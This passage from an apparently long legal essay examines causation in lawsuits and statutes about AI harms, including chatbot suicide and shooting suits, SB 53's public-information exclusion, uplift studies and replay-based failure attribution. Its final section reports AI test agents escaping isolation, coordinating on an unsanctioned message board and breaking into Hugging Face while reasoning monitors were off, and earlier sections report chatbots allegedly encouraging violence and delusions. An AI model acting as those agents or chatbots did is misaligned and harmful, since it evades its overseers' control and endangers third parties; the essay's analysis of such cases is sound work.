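Judges have let similar suits continue without deciding whether a chatbot caused a death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) notes that the judge in a suit against Character.AI, which offers chatbots that play characters, allowed most of the claims to proceed. At that stage, a judge assumes the allegations are true.

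In a 2026 case, the family of a man named Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself, alleges that ChatGPT told him his friends were trying to kill him and his mother was spying on him. OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss or pause the case because of a related suit in state court. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that the judge refused. The dispute was about which court should hear the case, so the ruling gives little guidance on causation.

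Lawsuits against social media companies raise a similar causal problem, because the young people suing often had other troubles. In a September 2025 ruling on the scientific evidence, Judge Carolyn Kuhl in Los Angeles allowed testimony from ten of the plaintiffs' eleven proposed experts but barred them from discussing what the companies intended, according to Bloomberg Law's *Social Media Giants Lose Challenge to Experts Testifying on Harm* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *Social media giants must stand trial* (2025) reports that two months later she sent the first cases to juries, with trials due to start in January 2026. If judges in the chatbot cases follow the same course, jurors will hear competing experts on what a product does to vulnerable users and decide whether it made the difference.

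### The Florida State University shooting

In April 2025 a gunman opened fire at Florida State University. Vandana Joshi, whose husband he killed, sued OpenAI in federal court in May 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had helped the gunman plan the attack and encouraged it. *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI* (Cross, 2026) reports that a survivor, Reese Gourley, also sued OpenAI in August.

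OpenAI responded publicly that the information ChatGPT gave the Florida State shooter was broadly available from public sources. Reason's *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting* (2026) goes further, calling it "silly to imagine" that he could not have carried out the attack without ChatGPT, since a basic internet search would have given him the same information. Unlike Tesla's argument, this one relies on a substitute that played no part in the attack, as does the argument that a rival AI system would have given the same help. Whether such a substitute should excuse a developer is a separate question.

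Even if the claim is right, it answers only part of the suit. A search engine might have supplied the same facts, but not necessarily the encouragement that Joshi alleges. Public availability also does not answer the complaint that OpenAI should have noticed the danger and warned someone. The relevant comparison for that complaint is the same conversation followed by a warning, and police who received one in time might have stopped the user even if he could easily have found the information elsewhere.

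In September 2026 OpenAI asked the court to dismiss Joshi's suit. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company argued it could not have known what the gunman was planning and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting. These arguments are about duty and foreseeability, so the judge could accept them without deciding whether the shooting would have happened anyway. Defendants usually contest liability for someone else's deliberate crime in this way. Such a crime, like suicide, can count as an intervening act unless the defendant had reason to foresee it and a duty to guard against it.

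Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that the parties have also argued about free speech, with Joshi telling the court in October that OpenAI could not use the First Amendment as a defense. If the judge dismisses the suit on either ground, the ruling will not decide causation. If the suit proceeds, OpenAI will be able to argue again that the information was available elsewhere, with evidence about what the gunman knew and what else he had read.

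### Florida's own cases against OpenAI

Rinkerman (2026) describes a criminal investigation of OpenAI by Florida's Attorney General and a separate civil lawsuit, the first by any state against the company and Altman. The Attorney General filed the *Complaint* (2026) in the civil case on 1 June. Its central allegation, according to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), is that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while the chatbot gave dangerous medical advice, helped users plan killings and offered instructions to children considering suicide. In September a federal judge sent the case back to state court, according to Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026).

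The civil suit largely avoids the problem of causation because it relies on consumer protection law. A court can decide whether OpenAI misled the public about safety without deciding whether any particular killing would have happened anyway.

The problem would be harder to avoid if the criminal investigation led to charges over the deaths. A charge of helping the gunman would depend more on intent than on whether he needed the help. But if the charge were based on carelessness, one of the defence's best arguments could be that the same information was easily available elsewhere, at least under the but-for test.

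## Does it matter that the same help was available elsewhere?

A developer may argue that its AI system added nothing because the information was already public, as OpenAI said about the Florida State University shooting, or because a rival company's system would have supplied it. Both arguments rely on a source that the person never used. Public availability is the better excuse because nobody did anything wrong by putting a chemistry textbook in a library, whereas a rival system may give dangerous help only because its developer was careless.

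Neither claim succeeds just because an alternative existed. Under the but-for test, it matters whether this person would have turned to the alternative, found it useful enough, and still done the harm. Suppose 100 people each want an AI system's help with a serious crime. If the system refused them all, 70 would get what they needed elsewhere and 30 would give up. Refusing would therefore prevent 30 crimes, even though the material is available to all 100. But a developer whose system carelessly helps all 100 might still pay nothing, because for each victim there is a 70% chance that the crime would have happened anyway.

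Evidence that the facts were public does not rebut a claim that the system encouraged the user, as in the Florida suit. The same is true of claims that the system corrected the user's mistakes, fitted a plan to the user's circumstances or, as an agent, carried out the plan itself.

### How statutes choose a baseline

Legislators who want to regulate the dangers that AI adds have to choose a baseline to compare it with. California has tried two. The first was in the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon.

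The bill excluded harm from information that an "ordinary person" could reasonably get from sources other than a "covered model". Roughly, a covered model took more than 10^26 computing operations and over $100 million to train. Smaller and cheaper AI models therefore counted as other sources, just as books did. The blogger thezvi read the exclusion this way in *Guide to SB 1047* and thought that every model that then existed was such a source. As cheaper models improved, the exclusion would have covered more information, and developers of the largest models would have been answerable for less harm.

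The baseline in SB 1047 could have affected large sums of money. According to thezvi, a developer whose failure to take reasonable care led to a critical harm could have faced a penalty of 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30% for later violations.

California's second attempt, the State of California's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), became law in September 2025. It defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's most advanced model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The definition excludes risks from information that the public can get "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model. A foundation model is a model of any size that is trained on broad data, designed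 for general use and adaptable to many tasks.

Under SB 53, therefore, a developer can cite a textbook as another source of the same help, but not a competitor's chatbot, however small. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists the exclusion among several changes that narrowed the bill in response to opposition.

The words "substantially similar form" limit the exclusion. If the facts needed for an attack are scattered across 40 specialist papers, and a model assembles them into a plan that a beginner can follow, the public sources arguably contain nothing similar to the plan. The exclusion also covers only information, so it does not protect a developer whose agent carries out a cyberattack itself.

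The wording leaves some awkward cases. An AI tool that does only one job is not a foundation model, so it counts as another source. It is also unclear whether the source is the website or the chatbot when somebody posts a chatbot's answer on a public website. If it is the website, each harmful answer that users publish widens the exclusion a little, and developers benefit from their own systems' earlier failures. A court could avoid this by treating the chatbot as the source wherever its answer appears.

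### New York's change of approach

New York began with a different approach. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, had no exclusion for public information. It instead limited a developer's responsibility when a human being used the model to do harm. Such harm counted as the result of the developer's activities only if all of these were true:

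- the developer's activities were a substantial factor in the harm;
- the person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence of those activities;
- a different design, security measures or safety protocols could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm.

The last condition might have let developers argue that rivals offered the same help. If the person could have switched to another system, a developer could say that no change to its own design would have prevented the harm.

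New York has since dropped this clause. According to the law firm Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amended version of the law on 27 March 2026, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repeals the 2025 article and replaces its definition of "critical harm", which contained the clause, with California's "catastrophic risk". New York therefore has California's exclusion for public information, and its developers cannot count rival models as public sources either.

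The amended act keeps a more modest provision that lets developers assert that "another person, entity, or factor" was responsible for a harm. This preserves whatever arguments they already had, including the argument that the same help was available from rivals, without making any of them a defence.

### Why these laws do not settle claims for damages

Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's amended RAISE Act settles whether the availability of the same help elsewhere matters when a victim sues for damages. Both acts require large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents. In California, the penalty for a violation is at most $1 million, and only the Attorney General can seek it. In New York, the maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and the act gives private individuals no right to sue over violations. Both acts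 leave existing rights and remedies unchanged, so a developer could benefit from the exclusion for public information and still owe damages in tort.

Lawyers will probably cite the exclusion anyway. A victim might argue that the legislature has already rejected the excuse that rival models offered the same help. The developer could reply that the definition only determines which risks a company must manage and report. That reply seems right, though a judge without precedent might still find the legislature's choice of baseline persuasive.

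SB 53's whistleblower protections do contain one rule about what would have happened anyway. If a developer dismisses a safety employee who reported a danger, the employee has to show only that the report was a contributing factor in the dismissal. The developer then has the heavy burden of proving, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway for legitimate and independent reasons. The legislature did not extend this rule to people whom an AI model injures.

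### If every developer points to the others

The argument about rivals is circular. Suppose three companies carelessly release models that will all answer the same dangerous request. A user asks the first model and uses its answer to hurt someone. The first company says the second company's model would have given the same answer. If the user had asked the second model, the second company could have said the same about the first. If this excuse works for one company, it works for all three, and none is responsible, even though the user would have got no help if all of them had been careful.

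All five agents voted in the reservoir case, but here two of the three models did nothing. That makes the first company's position worse under the NESS test. The test considers only actual conditions, so it counts the first model's answer but not the answers the other models would have given. The company can still use the but-for test, which allows a court to imagine the user typing the same request into another model.

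Philosophers have discussed the same excuse as a moral question. In his 1975 paper *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, Jonathan Glover considers a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons because someone else would otherwise take it. Glover also considers the related excuse that a contribution is too small to matter. In his example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village and each eats one villager's lunch, a bowl of 100 beans. The next week, troubled by conscience, each bandit instead takes one bean from every bowl. Each claims to have harmed nobody because no villager could notice the loss of a single bean, but the villagers are as hungry as before.

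Glover argues that imperceptible harms add up, so each bandit is responsible for a fraction of the hunger. This works for the bandits because each of them took some beans. It works less well against the scientist, whose refusal might change nothing. Glover took the scientist's excuse seriously, but pointed out that refusing can have side effects, such as influencing what other people do.

Derek Parfit gave a more direct answer in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He argued that an act that makes no difference by itself can still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. To avoid blaming bystanders, he counted only the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. In the example of the three models, that group is all three companies.

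This principle goes further than tort law. Under it, the two companies whose models the user never opened are open to criticism, but a court would not make them pay for an injury to which they contributed nothing. A court could still apply the principle to the first company by refusing to let it use the others' carelessness as a defence.

Parfit's argument is much weaker when the alternative is a library, because the smallest group that could have prevented the harm would include textbook writers, who had good reasons to write their books. Wright's distinction between innocent and wrongful causes gives the same result. If every developer had been careful, the user could still have gone to the library, but not to a careless rival. SB 53 makes nearly the same distinction, but nobody has to decide whether the rival was careless. Wright's distinction and SB 53 give different results when even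 a careful rival would have answered, perhaps because the request looked innocent.

### The case for allowing the excuse

A developer can make a good practical case that help available from rival models should count, especially when a rival model is free to download. Once thousands of people have copies, nobody can recall it. If it will answer a dangerous request, another developer's refusal may protect no one, while making that developer's model less useful to the nurses and security researchers who ask similar questions for good reasons.

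Refusal could even make matters worse. A company that runs a chatbot on its own computers can look for signs of danger and warn the police, but nobody is watching if the user switches to a downloaded model on a private laptop. A liability rule that pushes dangerous users toward downloaded models would be hard to defend, even if it punished a company that had behaved badly.

This argument depends on how many people would switch, and developers have an incentive to overestimate the number. In the earlier example, 30 of the 100 would-be criminals gave up when the system refused them. People act on impulse, lose interest, or don't know a less restrictive model exists. Even for those who would switch, the delay might give someone time to intervene.

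The argument also fits better under breach of duty than under causation. If a safeguard would protect almost nobody and would seriously inconvenience many honest users, a reasonable developer might leave it out, so omitting it would not be negligent. A court that treats this as a question of care can weigh the safeguard's benefits against its burdens. If the court treats it as a question of causation, a developer could escape liability for omitting a safeguard that imposed little burden and would have protected 30 people in every 100.

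### What uplift studies can show

Researchers try to measure what a system adds by running uplift studies. They recruit people with similar backgrounds, randomly assign them to two groups and give both groups the same tasks. One group is allowed to use the internet, and the other is also allowed to use an AI system. The uplift is the difference between the two groups' results.

The baseline depends on what the first group may use. If its members may not use AI, the study estimates what AI adds to public sources, which is close to the comparison in SB 53. If they may use a rival's model, the study estimates only what this system adds to the rival's, which will usually be less. People often call that smaller amount marginal risk when the added help is dangerous, but they also use the term for the risk that AI adds to books and search engines.

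Hong and colleagues (2026) report such a trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Between June and August 2025, 153 novices attempted a series of practical biology tasks in a working laboratory. Some could use AI models and the internet, and the rest could use only the internet. About 5.2% of the people with AI completed the whole series, compared with 6.6% of those without it. That is only four or five people in each group, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

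The group with AI did better on four of the five tasks. When the researchers pooled the results, they estimated that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore consistent with AI slightly reducing a novice's chances or more than doubling them. It is also poor evidence about the much more capable models of late 2026.

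Even a precise estimate of AI's average effect would not settle a lawsuit about one person. Suppose 10% of people succeed at a task without AI and 20% succeed with it. The AI may have enabled 10 more people in every hundred and made no difference to anyone else, in which case half of the successful users needed it. Or it may have misled the 10 who would have succeeded alone and enabled 20 others, in which case all of the successful users needed it. A study that compares only the averages cannot show which happened.

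An average uplift of zero in a study does not clear a developer, because a system can mislead some people and be indispensable to others. The user in a lawsuit may also differ from the study's volunteers. Someone with a biology degree and a shelf of textbooks probably needed the system less than the volunteers did, and someone who would have given up after an hour without encouragement probably needed it more.

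### When a rival has weaker safeguards

OpenAI's safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), includes a version of the argument about rivals. The policy requires strong safeguards before the company releases a model with certain dangerous capabilities. A clause headed "Marginal risk" lets OpenAI lower those safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has produced a system with such capabilities but without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support its claim that they are.

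The requirement to stay more protective than the rival is meant to prevent a race to the bottom, and it would stop two companies from repeatedly undercutting each other. But if one reckless developer appeared, every other developer with a similar clause could lower its safeguards to just above that developer's level, and each could truthfully say that its own change added little risk. The clause also doesn't require developers to restore their safeguards if the reckless developer improves or goes out of business.

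The framework is stricter about measuring what a model can do. A model reaches the "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if it gives novices meaningfully more help towards creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021 did. Fixing the date matters because small increases add up. Suppose each year's best model raises a novice's chance of success by five percentage points over the previous year's. After four years the increase totals 20 points, but a developer that compares its model only with the latest rival will never report more than five.

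OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to comply with SB 53 and European rules, keeps the 2021 baseline. Its rules for deciding whether a risk is acceptable make no allowance for what rivals have released. This document counts as OpenAI's framework under SB 53, so California's Attorney General could seek a penalty if the company broke it. The "Marginal risk" clause in the other document would be a doubtful excuse.

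OpenAI (2026) nevertheless described the *Preparedness Framework* as still "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company was revising the framework after its Astra model came close to the critical threshold for cybersecurity.

If OpenAI used the clause and someone was then hurt, the announcement could help both sides in a lawsuit. The victim could cite it as a public admission that the company had chosen weaker safeguards than it previously required. OpenAI could cite it as evidence, from before the lawsuit, that a less protected system was available, but would still lack evidence that this particular user would have switched to it.

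## Can anyone show what would have happened without the AI system?

Engineers can sometimes rerun an AI agent, which nobody can do with a gunman's search for information. In a counterfactual replay, they repeat a recorded sequence of the agent's actions with one action changed to see whether the outcome changes. Under good conditions, this lets them run the but-for test as an actual experiment instead of a thought experiment. But when a harm was overdetermined, changing one action doesn't change the outcome, so the investigator needs a rule for what else to change and what to hold fixed.

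### Changing some facts and holding others fixed

Halpern and the computer scientist Judea Pearl supply such a rule. An investigator first writes an equation for each event, showing what it depends on. The reservoir case needs only one equation: the valve opens if at least three agents vote to open it. The investigator then changes a possible cause, holds chosen other facts at their actual values, and recalculates the outcome. If the outcome changes, the possible cause was an actual cause.

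Holding facts fixed helps when one potential cause preempts another. In the case of the two fires three days apart, the second would have destroyed the house if the first had never started. In fact, the second fire never burned the house. If an investigator holds that fact fixed and removes the first fire, the house survives, so the first fire was a cause. Removing the second fire changes nothing, whatever else the investigator holds fixed.

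In the five-vote case, the valve opens whatever the first agent does if the other four votes are fixed, so changing one vote at a time identifies no cause. The definition therefore lets the investigator change several things together, provided that every change is needed. Switching votes one, two and three keeps the valve shut, but switching only two of them does not, so each of the three is part of a cause. The same is true of every other group of three, so all five votes count, as they do under the NESS test. The siren that sounds whenever three agents vote to open is not a cause, because keeping it silent leaves the valve open.

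The verdict depends on how accurately the equations describe what happened. If the investigator models the fires with a single equation in which the house burns if either fire starts, both fires count as causes, because the model leaves out which one reached the house first.

### The degree of responsibility

Causation in this sense is all or nothing, so a vote for the winner is as much a cause of the result in an 11–0 election as in a 6–5 election. To distinguish these cases, Halpern and Hana Chockler proposed a degree of responsibility equal to 1/(k+1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on this one contribution. At 11–0, five other voters must switch first, so each voter's degree is 1/6. At 6–5, no other voter needs to switch, so each of the six winning voters has a degree of 1.

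At the reservoir, the degree depends on how many surplus votes there were:

| Votes to open the valve | k | Degree for each firm behind a vote to open | Sum of the degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 1/2 | 2 |
| 5 | 2 | 1/3 | 5/3 |

The degrees do not add up to one, so they are not shares of the damage. A court that multiplied each firm's degree by the $10 million loss would collect about $16.7 million after a unanimous vote and $30 million after a three-to-two vote. A firm's degree also falls from 1 to 1/3 when two more firms are careless, even though its own conduct is the same.

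The degree of blame is the degree of responsibility a person could expect to have, given what they knew. Each marksman in the firing squad with one live rifle has a degree of blame of 1/10. Halpern notes that what someone should have known may matter more in law, a standard that would suit a negligence claim against a developer who never looked for a fault.

### Where a rival definition disagrees

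Beckers (2020), in *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation*, adds a condition to the NESS test. Conduct that passes the test is a cause only if some alternative conduct would not have caused the same result by the same route or part of it.

*Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (Beckers, 2023) gives an example that shows why the NESS test needs Beckers's condition. Two assassins are in position and only the second fires, killing the victim. If the first had fired, the victim would have collapsed before the second bullet arrived. The first assassin's failure to fire was therefore a link in the chain that let the second bullet hit, and the NESS test, applied link by link, absurdly counts it as a cause of death. Beckers's condition excludes the failure to fire because firing would have killed the victim through part of the same chain.

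The rival definitions give the same result for the five votes but differ on two other cases. In one, someone loads a gun for a second person, who does not fire it. A third person, who shoots only if the second does not, then kills a prisoner. Halpern and Pearl's definition counts the loading as part of a cause, because the prisoner would have lived if the second person had pulled the trigger of an empty gun. Beckers's definition does not. The same difference could arise if an AI agent writes a command to delete a hospital's records, a second agent never runs it, and a backup agent then deletes the records with its own command. Beckers's definition would favor the first agent's developer, because it would not count writing the unused command as a cause.

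In the other case, a gang leader orders obedient members to join in a shooting. The leader and members all fire at once, and any one bullet would have killed the victim. Under Halpern and Pearl's definition, only the leader is a cause, because without the leader nobody would have fired. Beckers counts the members too. Oddly, the members would also be causes under Halpern and Pearl's definition if the leader had given the order without firing. Beckers's answer seems closer to what a court would say, and it matters for systems in which one agent acts and also instructs others to do the same. The firms that supplied the obedient agents should not escape responsibility just because the agent in charge joined in.

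If responsibility required raising the probability of the harm, no member of a reliable firing squad would be responsible for the death, since each knows it will happen whatever they do. Beckers therefore also holds people responsible if they could have lowered their chance of causing the harm without making the harm more likely. The reservoir case meets this condition if all five agents always err together, 10% of the time. One firm's check would not have reduced the risk of a flood, but it would have reduced that firm's chance of causing one from 10% to zero. Beckers calculates the degree of responsibility by multiplying the second effect by a weight and adding it to the first, but leaves the weight open, so the firm's degree could be 0.1 or 0.01. This is a theory of moral responsibility, and a court would need a separate reason to impose liability on the basis of it.

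### Looking for a single culprit

Most researchers studying failures in groups of AI agents look for one agent and one mistake. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces Who&When, a collection of failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems in which annotators marked the responsible agent and the decisive step. The best automated method in the paper named the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%. In all the methods, a language model, called a judge, read the log without rerunning any part of the task.

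Judges have become better at finding the right step, but not the right agent. *DeFA* (2026) tested a judge that reads step by step, using three different language models. It named the right agent in 41.3% to 46.7% of cases and the right step in 22.3% to 27.2%.

Even a high score for locating the failed step can mislead, because always naming the last step is correct 67% to 96% of the time on existing collections, according to a finding cited in *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026). Omissions are a particular problem. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), when an agent fails without making a wrong change, the label goes at the point where the agent gave up, because there is nothing better to mark.

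A larger collection, Who&When Pro, starts from successful runs. According to *ReCast* (2026), the collection's makers inserted one error into each run and kept only the 12,326 runs in which the error turned success into failure. The resulting labels are much more reliable than an annotator's judgment, although *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found superficial cues in the collection that can help a judge guess them. But every failure in the collection has a but-for cause, because the method excludes runs that would have failed anyway. A perfect score on Who&When Pro would therefore be little evidence that a judge could handle the reservoir case.

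Experiments with two errors come closer. *VERSE* (2026) inserted pairs of faults into successful runs and found that 81.0% then failed, more than with either fault alone. That figure includes both runs that needed both faults to fail and runs that either fault alone would have ruined, and only the second kind is overdetermined.

### How Audita works

Du and Chen designed Audita to handle shared causes. It requires a special kind of record, made before anything goes wrong, and then works in four steps:

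1. Each agent signs every message it sends, lists the earlier messages it is acting on, and states the effect it intends. The system seals the messages in batches with a cryptographic fingerprint. The vendor, operator and insurer all hold the fingerprint, so anyone can detect a later alteration.
2. After an accident, the operator defines the harm, such as a robot coming within half a metre of a person. Audita traces the messages that led to it and discards any whose intended effect never reached the outcome. Du and Chen call this the gate. It removes preempted commands.
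3. Audita searches for the smallest sets of changes that would have prevented the harm. It grades each set at 1/(|X|+|W|), where |X| is the number of messages changed and |W| is the number held at their actual values. For the five votes, it changes three and holds none fixed, so each vote gets 1/3.
4. It re-runs the events with those changes, and reports a cause only if the risk of harm falls by at least a margin chosen in advance.

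The resulting report covers duty, breach, causation and harm separately for each participant. It can therefore show that an agent contributed to the harm without breaking a rule, or broke a rule without affecting the outcome. Du and Chen offer the report as evidence for courts and insurers and do not claim it divides liability.

They also prove that Audita identifies the same causes as the NESS test when adding a command can never prevent the harm. The valve example meets this condition, but it would not if a fifth vote to open triggered a safety lock. The result covers only which messages count as causes, because the NESS test assigns no degrees.

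### What the experiments found

Du and Chen first tested Audita on teams of language models solving mathematical word problems. Each team had a planner, three solvers, an aggregator that combined their answers, and a verifier. The researchers inserted errors and, for each method, added up the differences between the degrees of responsibility it assigned and the correct ones. The total averaged 0.589 for a language-model judge and 0.159 for Audita, which was not given the right answers to the problems.

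Most of that advantage came from rules about what each agent was supposed to do. Without those rules, Audita's error was 0.408, the same as a simpler method that changes one message at a time. The rules mattered because 138 of the 145 harmful incidents had two culprits, a solver that made a mistake and an aggregator that failed in its duty to combine the answers properly. Du and Chen noticed a similar pattern in Who&When, where in 58.7% of the logs an agent with a supervisory role stayed silent through the decisive error and was not the labelled culprit. These look like the oversight failures that can produce double omissions.

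The second set of tests used simulated factory accidents. In one pair of accidents, two agents each sent a command to speed up a machine. Both commands took effect in the first accident, but in the second a lock had disabled one of the machines. The written messages were identical, so a judge reading only the messages had to give the same answer for both accidents and be wrong about one. Audita gave each agent a degree of 1/2 in the first accident and found that the agent whose machine was disabled had not caused the second. Audita also blamed no one in 300 accidents that were nobody's fault, while the language-model judges named a culprit every time, even though their instructions allowed them to answer "NONE".

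Audita made no errors on these accidents. Because Du and Chen defined the correct answers using the same degree of responsibility and the same duties that Audita applies, this doesn't show that a court should use its numbers. They calculated the answers with separate software, though, so the result is good evidence that Audita computes what it is meant to compute.

Du and Chen based their scenarios on 42 public records of robot accidents, none of which was overdetermined. Where several things went wrong, all of them were needed to cause the accident. Du and Chen took the overdetermined scenario from legal and philosophical writing instead. The records go back to 1984 and mostly concern single industrial robots, so they may be a poor guide to groups of agents built on the same model. They are still evidence against Du and Chen's claim that overdetermined outcomes are routine.

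The search also becomes impractical with many interacting messages, because each additional message roughly doubles the time. It took 0.92 seconds with eight messages and 62 seconds with 14. At that rate, 30 messages would take about 47 days.

### When a replay is not the same run

Audita's guarantees hold only if engineers can re-run every component exactly, the agents influence one another only through recorded messages, and nobody steals a signing key.

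Restoring a saved copy of a software environment may not reproduce the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved an environment at 24 points partway through its tasks, restored the saved copies, and continued with a fixed script in place of an AI model. The environment's tools failed at random. The restored copies departed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when the failure rate was 5%, and in 20 cases when it was 20%, although the copies always agreed with one another. The saved files did not include the environment's position in its sequence of random numbers, and once the researchers restored that too, every difference disappeared.

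An expert witness could therefore get the same answer from five identical replays and still be wrong about what happened. The remedy is to replay the events unchanged first and check that the replay matches the original record. In this experiment, the errors never altered the final result because the script retried each failed tool until it worked. An AI agent might have reacted to the failures differently, but the experiment did not test this.

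Models that run on another company's servers are harder to replay exactly. Pakhomov and Nijkamp re-sent identical requests to one such model with the same random seed, and none of the four repeated calls gave the original answer, whereas all 34 did on a server they controlled. The sample is tiny, but it illustrates why exact replay needs fixed model weights and a controlled environment. For hosted models, an investigator can only run the replay many times and compare how often the harm occurs.

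That takes many replays. Du and Chen give a formula for how large the observed fall in risk must be before Audita reports a cause on a hosted model. If the investigator accepts a 5% chance of a false report and runs 100 replays with the action and 100 without it, the fall must exceed the chosen margin by about 30 percentage points. With 1,000 of each, it must exceed the margin by about 9 points.

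The answer is then a probability, which a court has to compare with the standard of proof. Suppose a hosted agent deletes a company's files in 90% of replays, but in only 40% once the missing safeguard is added. If the safeguard never makes things worse, it would have prevented 50 of every 90 deletions, or about 56%. That is just enough to meet the civil standard of proof, but far below the criminal standard.

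A replay also needs a control, because an agent may succeed on a second attempt without any help. Canale and Soulis included one in a test of how well AI models diagnose failures. They restored a simulated shop's computer system to the moment before a chosen step, substituted the action the model recommended, and let the original agent continue from there, five times. They then did the same with the agent's original action and subtracted the success rate of those runs. Across 62 failures, the recommendations of the best of 13 models led to a success rate 51.3 percentage points higher than repeating the original action did.

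This is the "would have happened anyway" argument in reverse, since the subtraction removes successes that would have happened anyway. But finding a way to repair a failure doesn't necessarily identify its cause. A well-chosen late action can rescue a task that an earlier mistake endangered, as a surgeon can save the victim of a careless driver. For five of the failures, no model found a repair. Some of those may have needed two changes, as an overdetermined failure would, or the models may have missed a single change that would have worked.

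### Whose carelessness does the replay test?

The legal baseline is the agent that a careful firm would have supplied, so removing an agent's vote from the record is not equivalent to doing the check that its supplier skipped. In the reservoir example, the careful firm's agent is assumed to vote to keep the valve shut, but in a real case somebody would have to build that agent. Retraining a model to remove one fault can change its behaviour in other ways, and the two sides would probably produce different "careful" versions. Du and Chen let the parties register a standard of proper conduct in advance, such as the vendor's own agent with clean instructions, which would at least stop them from choosing a version after seeing the result.

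The choice of standard strongly affects who is found culpable. When Du and Chen kept the causal facts the same and changed only the rules of conduct, the finding changed in 69.8% of cases. Audita also assesses agents by what they did in the recorded messages, while a developer's carelessness usually happens months earlier. An agent that followed every registered rule but misread the gauge would be cleared, even if its developer had been negligent.

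Separating causation from breach protects innocent participants. Du and Chen programmed one agent to do harm only if it received an ordinary message from another. Without the message there would have been no harm, so the innocent sender was a but-for cause. In all 600 trials of this kind of attack and a related kind, the innocent agent's degree of responsibility was 1, but it was never found culpable because it had broken no rule. A developer could be framed in the same way if a court treated a high degree of responsibility as proof of fault.

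### What no record contains

Audita cannot detect influence that bypasses the record. When Du and Chen deliberately moved 31% of the coordination between agents off the record, Audita missed 0.157 of the responsibility but did not shift any of it onto innocent agents. Du and Chen also exclude harms that build up gradually rather than occurring in a single event, which may rule out a complaint about months of conversation with a chatbot.

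It is harder to show what the person would have done than what the AI system would have done. If OpenAI has kept the version of ChatGPT that Adam Raine used, an engineer could restore it, add a rule that it must end conversations about self-harm, and see what it would have written, but not how Raine would have responded. After the first changed reply, the rest of the recorded conversation is no longer evidence of what he would have said, because he was responding to the original replies. Researchers often use a language model to play the human side, as *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* did for airline and shop customers. In a lawsuit over a death, such a simulation would mostly be evidence of how the language model behaves, rather than of what the person would have done.

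Hindsight also distorts claims about what a supervisor would have caught. Canale and Soulis also asked five AI models to watch tasks as they unfolded and step in at most once. One of the best models at diagnosing failures afterwards was the worst of the five at preventing them, scoring 14.5 points lower on the same runs. An expert who can identify the decisive step after an accident has not shown that a reviewer would have spotted it in time.

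Replay is therefore most useful for safeguards that work without anyone's cooperation. In the Key Largo case, an engineer with the car's sensor data could test whether a different braking system would have stopped the car, but not whether George McGee would have looked up if a camera had triggered a warning.

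## When many agents or firms contributed, who pays and how much?

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI was running all of them to test its models' hacking skills, and had meant to keep them apart from one another and off the internet. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and reasoning. They found that about 1,200 agents had shared an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

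### One company behind every agent

Perhaps no single agent was needed. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached some milestones that one agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even given a long time. The 700 agents therefore look more like threshold causes than duplicative causes. A few mattered more than the rest, including one that made an early discovery and another that coordinated much of the attack. But many similar agents were working on the same problem, so another might have made the same discovery a little later. Some agents refused to take part, and the attack went ahead without them.

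If 700 people had carried out this attack, each could have argued that the other 699 would have succeeded without them. OpenAI can't make that argument, because it ran all 700 agents. The but-for question can therefore be whether the attack would have happened if the company had taken proper care. That care would have affected all the agents at once, so it doesn't matter if there were more agents than the attack needed.

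The baseline is the same test run carefully, rather than no test. Much of the evidence comes from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The company already had monitors that checked its models' written reasoning for misbehaviour, but did not run them on this test. It says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

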